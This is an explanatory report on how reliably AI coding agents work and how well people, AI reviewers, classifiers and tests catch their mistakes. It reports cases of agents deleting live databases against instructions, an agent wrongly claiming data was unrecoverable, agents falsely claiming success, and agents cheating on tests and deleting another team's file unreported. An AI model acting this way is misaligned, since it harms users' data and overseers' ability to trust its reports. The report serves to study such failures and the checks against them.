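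Scores fell most in software engineering, where the average partial-credit score dropped from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.59, 0.57 and finally 0.44 on the longest. Document processing barely changed, going from 0.74 to 0.71. On software tasks longer than 30 minutes, the four best models had a pass@1 of 75 to 82 percent, while Llama 3.3 70B managed 12 percent and Llama 3.1 8B almost none. The steep decline in the software average therefore comes mainly from weaker models. Although the decay curve is defined using pass^k, the published result tables give only pass@1 and partial credit, so they don't show how often a model succeeded three times out of three.

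The variance factor is hard to use because it mostly reflects how the success rate changed. Pass-or-fail results vary more as the success rate gets closer to 50 percent. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest factor, 2.60, because its success rate fell from 94 percent on the shorter tasks to 83 percent on the longer ones. Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models that combine a high factor with a high success rate on long tasks. But a model that stayed at 94 percent would be the better choice, even though its factor would be about 1.

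The meltdown measure has a similar weakness. It flagged DeepSeek V3, one of the best models, in 19 percent of runs on the longest tasks and most of the weaker models in none. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them. The measure may also flag ordinary work that needs many different tools. It would miss an agent that repeats one command forever, because it counts repeated use of a single tool as orderly.

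### Does inconsistency matter if a check can pick the good run?

Variation between runs is arguably an advantage. If the shop owner could always recognise a correct result, Agent B would complete 99.97 percent of jobs within five attempts, while Agent A would stay at 80 percent. Real agents also benefit from repeated attempts. DeepSWE rose from 34.4 to 52.9 percent with five attempts, and repeated attempts also helped in BOBA-Bench.

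All these gains depend on being able to tell which attempts succeeded. Benchmarks use hidden tests for this, which a real team doesn't have. Suppose Agent B makes two attempts at each job. Both attempts succeed on 64 percent of jobs, and exactly one succeeds on another 32 percent, so a team with a perfect check would get a correct result on 96 percent. With a reviewer whose discrimination score is 0.55 to 0.64, like Claude Opus 4.5 after seeing the finished work, the team would get a correct result on only 82 to 84 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because part of the score may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same task.

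Better checks do exist, such as Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues used to choose among finished attempts.

But no check can pick a good run if every run is wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that submit the same wrong fix repeatedly, with such silent failures occurring at rates as high as 80 percent. Someone who compared five of these attempts would see matching answers and might mistake the agreement for a sign of quality. *Consistency Is Not Correction* points out that even perfect error detection doesn't help if the replacement is also wrong.

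A team that stops checking an agent's work loses most of the benefit of retries. The relevant success rate for a one-off job is then pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For a job that recurs k times, it is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

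## What do records from real software work show?

Developers merge about three quarters of the pull requests that coding agents open on GitHub. Some studies find that developers later undo agents' changes less often than people's, but another finds that they fix agents' changes about 1.6 times as often as people's. Real projects have no hidden tests, so a mistake enters the record only when someone notices it.

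### What a merge records

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Its curated part holds 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers merged 71 percent of them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that the merge rate ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI Codex to 43 percent for GitHub Copilot. The rate also varied by type of change, with developers merging 84 percent of documentation changes, 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of changes meant to make a program faster.

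Developers merge people's pull requests somewhat more often than agents'. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), developers merged 77 percent of agents' closed pull requests and 83 percent of people's. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, with 84 percent merged for agents and 91 percent for people.

A merge shows that someone accepted a change, but that person may not have looked at it closely, or at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61 percent of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found review records for only 5 percent of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51 percent of Copilot's. Codex therefore had the highest merge rate of the agents but the least review on GitHub. Some Codex users probably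 checked changes before opening a pull request and discarded the bad ones, which left no record.

A rejected pull request is also weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. Watanabe and colleagues attribute most rejections to the project's circumstances, such as someone else having already fixed the bug, rather than to flawed code. In another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 36 percent of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. If that share applied to the 23 percent of closed pull requests that developers rejected, about 8 percent of all closed pull requests would be clear failures.

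### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A benchmark has the opposite weakness, since it runs tests but nobody decides whether the change is good enough to keep. METR (2026) compared the two standards by having four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. Two maintainers were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

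Reviewers' decisions are noisy, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers who wrote each change. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scores 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

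The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The change didn't fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

If a team lets a program merge whatever passes the tests, poorly written code will slow later work, while a change that doesn't fix the problem will be merged as a mistake that even the hidden tests missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many of the rejections were for such functional errors. Code quality explained much of the difference between the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing better code, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

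METR doesn't conclude that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers had to work without the projects' automatic checks, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

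### What happens after the merge

Researchers look for two signs of trouble in merged code. One is a revert, which undoes an earlier change, and the other is a later change that repairs it. Kraishan measured reverts and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured repairs, both using AIDev:

| Author | Merged | Revert within 90 days | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
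| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the fewest reverts and the most fixes, so the two measures don't even agree on which agent is best. (The figures for Claude Code are shaky, as its 3.2 percent is two pull requests out of 63.)

Part of the explanation is how the studies counted reverts. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. This method can count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, which may be why even the human rate is as high as 11.5 percent. It also misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without mentioning a revert. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports much lower rates per commit,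 1.1 percent for Claude Code and 1.6 percent for people in the same projects. Developers also revert code for reasons other than defects, such as a redesign.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for bug fixes that touched one of the same files within 30 days of an agent's merged pull request, and found one for 22.9 percent of these pull requests. To check whether each fix repaired the earlier change, two people labelled a sample of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the rest. The labels confirmed a repair for only 4.5 percent of the pull requests, so counting every later bug fix in the same file would have made the problem look about five times as common.

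In the months with data on both agents and people, 3.7 percent of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In 70 percent of the agents' cases, the agent that made the change also wrote the fix. This may explain some of the difference, because people who can get a fix in minutes may fix faults that others would leave alone.

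All these rates mix an agent's mistakes with other people's attention. For reverts:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that someone reverts

An agent that makes fewer faulty changes can have a higher revert rate if developers notice more of its faults. Suppose 10 percent of one agent's changes are faulty, but developers notice only 30 percent of the faults because they are in rarely used features. If developers revert a third of the faults they notice and patch the others, the revert rate is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.33, or about 1 percent. A second agent works on the checkout page, where developers notice 90 percent of the faults and again revert a third of those. Only 5 percent of its changes are faulty, but its revert rate is about 1.5 percent.

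### Does agents' code last as long?

A third approach is to follow individual lines of code and see how soon someone changes them. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found that developers replaced agents' lines about as often as people's, but that the rate of corrections was 49 percent higher for agents' lines. People made more than half of the bug fixes in agents' code, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents mostly fixed their own.

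*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such findings depend on the method by analysing 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. For Devin, the most autonomous of the agents, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed developers changing its code sooner than human code. But those analyses treated every line as separate evidence, although a single clean-up can change thousands of lines. With a correction for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when the labels were shuffled at random. Code from the more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

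The finding about extra corrections also depends on how researchers decide that a change is a correction. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgment (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while language models reached about 0.7, roughly as well as two people agree with each other. In these open-source projects, any difference between agents' code and people's is small enough that the choice of method can change which looks better. The comparison covers only merged code, so it excludes anything reviewers had kept out.

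### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, and the company labelled about 90 percent of all pull requests as AI-written.

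To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI use raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI had caused it.

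The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from 19 to 84 percent.

By April 2026, AI use had raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and pull requests 1.8-fold, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. That rate should have risen if lighter human review had let many more faults through. The fall is some of the best available evidence that a company can review less without an immediate drop in quality.

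He and colleagues counted pull requests that were reverts, without tracing which change each one undid, so their data don't show whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than others. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this probably only reflects that developers undo changes by hand rather than with AI. Reverts also come later than the changes they undo, so when output is growing fast, their share of pull requests falls even if the same proportion of changes is eventually reverted.

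He and colleagues also looked for follow-up fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. The comparison is rough because it lacks data on which files each change touched.

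The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

### Faults that reach users

Reverts and follow-up fixes don't show how many faults customers ran into. The study by He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, and they say their measures miss defects and incidents. A typo in a code comment and a wrong discount that customers complain about for a month can each count as one fix.

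Measuring this requires tracing each reported bug back to the change that caused it. Researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ, which starts from a bug fix and looks for the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Its results are fragile. According to studies that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab cite, switching the program that compares file versions changes the result for 6 to 13 percent of bug fixes, and a third of bug reports are misclassified before the algorithm runs.

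*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* looks at files in which a person fixed a bug and checks who made the previous commit to each file. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This suggests that its commits cause fewer bugs than others do, but the previous commit may not have caused the bug, and agents may work more on new files than on old, fault-prone ones.

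### Tasks finished without help

A company can also measure how often its agents finish a job without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the ones staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March.

That is well short of what benchmarks suggest. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50 percent time horizon is about a work week, 10 to 20 times as long as these tasks. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may keep the easy ones for themselves, or hand over harder ones as the agents improve, and either choice would affect the success rate separately from the agents' ability.

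Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. At those rates, a team whose work is four fifths monitoring and one fifth writing such code would see a success rate of 68 percent. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 36 percent, so a team deciding what to leave unchecked needs a separate figure for each kind of work.

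Whether the agent worked unaided also matters. In OpenAI's September data on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Counting every success as unaided would therefore have more than doubled the apparent rate of unaided success.

### How many real actions are irreversible?

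Records of pull requests and completed tasks leave out most of an agent's individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines these actions using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Nearly half were for software engineering.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as, in Anthropic's example, sending an email to a customer. Most of these actions were presumably what someone wanted, so the figure measures exposure to irreversible mistakes rather than how often they happen. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 21 percent of 30-action runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.992^30). They probably cluster in certain jobs, though, which would leave most runs with none.

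About 80 percent of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent figure is an upper bound, because Claude labeled the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. Claude also labeled each action from its immediate context, which often doesn't show whether a database is live or a test copy, or whether a backup exists.

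Supervision also changes with experience. New Claude Code users let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Stepping in after a mistake works for a bad edit, which can be undone, but not for an email that has already been sent.

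### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

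The ban on changes existed only as an instruction in the conversation. No approval prompt or permission limit stopped the command, and the agent was working directly on the live database instead of a copy. Replit later began separating working copies from live databases automatically.

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club online courses, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent had created some duplicate resources by mistake and tried to remove them with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a stored list. The list also included the live course platform, so one command deleted the platform, along with a database of two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

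Grigorev says they let the agent proceed because deleting the resources this way sounded reasonable. Nobody read the list of what the command would delete, and no setting protected the database from deletion. Grigorev has since reviewed every such list and run destructive commands by hand.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

Incidents like these show which safeguards were missing, but not how often agents destroy data. Calculating a rate requires a count of actions as well as incidents. Twenty deleted databases reported by the press in a year would be one per 50 million actions if agents took 1 billion actions that year, but one per 5 billion if they took 100 billion. If people used agents four times as much, reports could double even as the rate halved.

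The count of incidents is also unreliable. Lemkin and Grigorev chose to write about what happened, but a company with worried customers has good reason not to. If a team restores deleted data from a backup in five minutes, people outside the team may never hear about it.

Even a complete count of incidents has to be divided by the right set of actions. An agent without access to a live database can't delete one, so including its actions makes the rate look lower than it is for agents with access. For the mug shop, the relevant rate is harmful deletions divided by the actions agents took while they had access to a live database. Anthropic's sample doesn't provide that rate because it records what agents did, not what harm followed. A company could calculate the rate for its own systems if it logged its agents' actions, their permissions and every incident, including the ones it quickly reversed.

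## How well do people, AI reviewers and tests catch an agent's mistakes?

Removing a check lets through only the mistakes it would have caught, and some common checks catch very few. When 1,053 testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one at a time, they blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, while a second AI model blocked 89 percent. Reviewing finished code probably catches more, but most teams don't measure how much it catches.

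Suppose the mug shop's agent attempts 20 dangerous commands in a year and the owner reviews every command by hand. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, the owner would stop about three of them and let the other 17 run. Turning off the approval prompts would let about three more through.

### Approving commands one at a time

The 13.6 percent comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic calls the second model, which stands in for the person, a classifier.

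A research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier judged the same 1,053 commands:

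| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only slightly, from 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent (943 commands). People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had missed commands independently.

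People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed flat. An owner who answers dozens of prompts a day probably blocks closer to 5 percent of dangerous commands than 17 percent.

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one change in 300 is unsafe, as the benchmark runs suggested, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99 percent. The planted commands are much better evidence of how well people catch mistakes. People reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and people see it before they have clicked through many prompts, but a rejection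 may only mean that the person wanted something different.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. Prompts catch no mistakes in those sessions, so auto mode adds a check there rather than replacing one.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had no real shop or customer data to lose, so someone working on a live database might read more carefully than they did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

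Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

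This is weaker evidence, because the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, seriously harmful sessions would make up 6.3 and 2.4 percent of those flagged, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The grading model can also make mistakes.

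The classifier's first published results, from March 2026, were less impressive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

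Those results reflect a deliberate trade-off between missing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. By itself, it missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 cases but raised false alarms on 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags. This cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.4 percent but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

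False alarms disrupt work less here than with a human reviewer, because the blocked agent is told the reason and usually finds another approach. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) independently tested three products' checkers on actions the user had not authorised. It found far more misses than Anthropic did, but the number fell sharply once the checker received an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

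A high detection rate for dangerous commands also doesn't measure how well auto mode catches bugs. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project's own code without a check by the classifier, because people can review those edits later. In the mug shop, it might stop the agent from publishing the payment key, but it would not catch a wrong discount. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

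### How closely do people read agents' code?

Someone reviewing a pull request has more time and context than someone answering a prompt, but often there is no sign that a person reviewed it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61 percent of the agent pull requests in AIDev had no recorded review. AI agents alone had reviewed another 23 percent, and a person had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

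Those figures partly reflect differences between projects. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's. But 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2 percent on people's pull requests.

Comment counts are a poor measure of attention, because a maintainer can read every line and approve without commenting, and a comment of just "thanks" counts as human review. Duma and colleagues therefore don't treat their results as proof that people oversee agents less.

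*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were also commenting less on open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of the early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent on the others. If pull requests have grown, some of the drop may reflect their size rather than less reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that the code had more to fix rather than that people reviewed it more closely.

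*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up with reviewing code. Of the respondents, 82 percent said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. However, 58 percent said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. At 47 percent of respondents' organisations, agents review code that they wrote.

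Only 22 percent of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users. Without that count, a team can't tell what share of mistakes its reviewers catch or what it would lose by dropping review.

### What share of bugs does review find?

To measure a reviewer's detection rate, researchers need a list of the bugs the reviewer could have found. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built one from the history of 98 open-source projects. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, people found the bug only later, and the team traced it back to the pull request that introduced it.

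AI reviewers then reviewed the same pull requests without knowing that each contained a bug. They ranked their comments by severity, and a bug counted as found if one of the top five comments described it.

| | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

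The 50 percent figure for people comes from Yang and colleagues' choice to include equal numbers of bugs that people caught and missed, so it doesn't measure how often people catch bugs. They report that the bugs they collected also split almost evenly, but that split depends on how many of each kind they sampled. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true human rate for these projects could be well below 50 percent.

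Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at a cost of about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model from February, had found 47.7 percent of all the bugs, and that share rose by 24 percentage points in five months.

Adding a person to the AI reviewer raises detection by 10 points here, compared with 0.6 points for permission prompts. The gain depends on how many bugs people catch. Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had found, so if people find only 30 percent of all bugs, adding a person raises detection by about 6 points.

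That calculation also assumes that the two work separately and someone combines their findings. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received an AI-written review. With the review, the developers found more minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones or save time.

The 71.9 percent overstates how well Claude Opus 5 would work as an automatic gate. It left about six comments per pull request, and someone has to decide which of them matter. Its top comment alone identified the bug only 42 percent of the time. Every pull request in the benchmark contained a bug, so the results don't show how often the reviewer would flag correct code. In BOBA-Bench, where reviewers had to accept or reject each change, the best one caught only about 23 percent of the mistakes that agents had missed in their own work.

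AI reviewers also did up to 25.5 percent worse on another 800 tasks, from two large private codebases at one company, than on the public projects. A reader could see 46 percent of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, but only 23 percent of those in the private codebases. Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the performance gap to this difference. The models may also have seen some of the public code during training.

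People were relatively good at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI reviewers at spotting severe bugs. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and their odds of finding a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer focused on confirming the fix pays less attention to what else it might break. So a fix to the shop's discount code is one of the harder changes for an AI reviewer to check.

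No reviewer can reliably find a bug that breaks a rule the code doesn't reveal. In small experiments with planted bugs, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI review caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on how much specialist knowledge was needed to spot them. One bug divided annual insurance premiums by 365, which looks sensible unless the reviewer knows that the insurer counts the actual days in each year.

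A review also has to be able to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, after which a rejected change can still go ahead, from a gate, which blocks it. If a program merges the pull request before anyone reads the comments, an AI reviewer that finds 72 percent of bugs prevents none of them.

### When the agent checks its own work

Coding agents almost always check their work before they finish, and this helps a good deal, but many wrong solutions get through. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on a version of Terminal-Bench. AI judges marked the point in each run at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers rebuilt the computer's state at that point, ran the official tests, and compared the results with what the agent's own checks then found:

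- The agents checked 99.5 percent of their first solutions.
- Their checks exposed 61 percent of the wrong ones.
- They repaired 49 percent of the wrong solutions they had detected.
- When their checks reported an error, the solution really was wrong 93 percent of the time.
- When their checks found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 52 percent of the time.

Out of every 100 wrong first solutions, the agents noticed about 61 but repaired only about 30. Success rates still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last, so a team that stopped agents from checking their own work would get far fewer correct solutions.

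The 52 percent figure is low partly because the tasks were hard. The averages imply that only about 30 percent of the agent's first solutions were right, so many of the solutions that passed its checks were wrong. If 90 percent of first solutions had been right, about 95 percent of those that passed the same checks would have been correct. The chance that a passing solution is correct therefore depends on how often the agent's first solutions are right, as well as on the checks.

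An agent's final report is even weaker evidence. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed Terminal-Bench runs by Kimi K3 in one harness. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work, and the official tests failed on that point each time.

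*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often failed runs end with a claim of success. Agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs in simulated airline and retail customer service, and in 75.8 percent of failed runs when they wrote code to operate personal apps. The 75.8 percent figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and excludes runs that ended without any report.

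In simulated telecom support, where the simulated customer could see whether the problem was fixed, only 3 percent of failures ended with a false claim. This was the only setting of its kind in the study, so something else about telecom support may explain the difference. But the result is consistent with BOBA-Bench, where one outside message let agents repair mistakes that their own tests had missed.

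AI judges were bad at recognising agents' false claims of success. On the customer-service runs, they never scored above 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) at telling false claims from true ones, because they took confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple statistical program that looked at the words in each transcript reached 0.83, but it needed labelled runs to learn from, which a small team may not have.

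Having an agent do a task several times and comparing the answers doesn't reliably catch mistakes either. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted professional office tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same answer, it was wrong 34 percent of the time. The results were better than with a majority vote when the same model searched the source files for evidence against the shared answers and also used the files to settle disagreements. A model can catch some of its own mistakes if it goes back to the evidence instead of rereading its answer.

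### When passing the tests is all that counts

Automatic tests are the easiest check to keep after a team drops human review, but they can miss honest mistakes. On one benchmark, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the hidden tests. Tests also don't protect against an agent that cheats to pass them.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the tracker's figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

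| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model can therefore change the cheating rate almost eightyfold. A team that relies on tests alone runs a much higher risk of accepting a solution that cheats from Gemini 3.8 Flash than from GPT-6.2 Astra, even if both models pass the same share of tests.

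Besides cheating on tests, Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose as cheating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It would have passed a test that measured free space, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

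Cheating also depends on what the agent knows about the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Agents are in much the same position when a team merges whatever passes the tests. Even if the tests worked well while a person was also reading the code, that doesn't show how well they will work alone.

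Rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop other agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated 94 percent of the time. When the agents' shared record of past attempts showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, they still cheated 34 percent of the time. Teams whose agents share such a record may need to remove cheats from it as well as block them.

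Asking an agent about its behaviour afterwards is not a dependable safeguard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran security tests on five models, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. When asked about it later, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

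Hidden tests make this kind of cheating harder, since an agent can't write code to fit a test it has never seen. But someone has to write those tests, keep them out of the agent's reach, and add new ones as the program grows.

### What a machine-checked proof can replace

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an agent then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the agent or read the proof.

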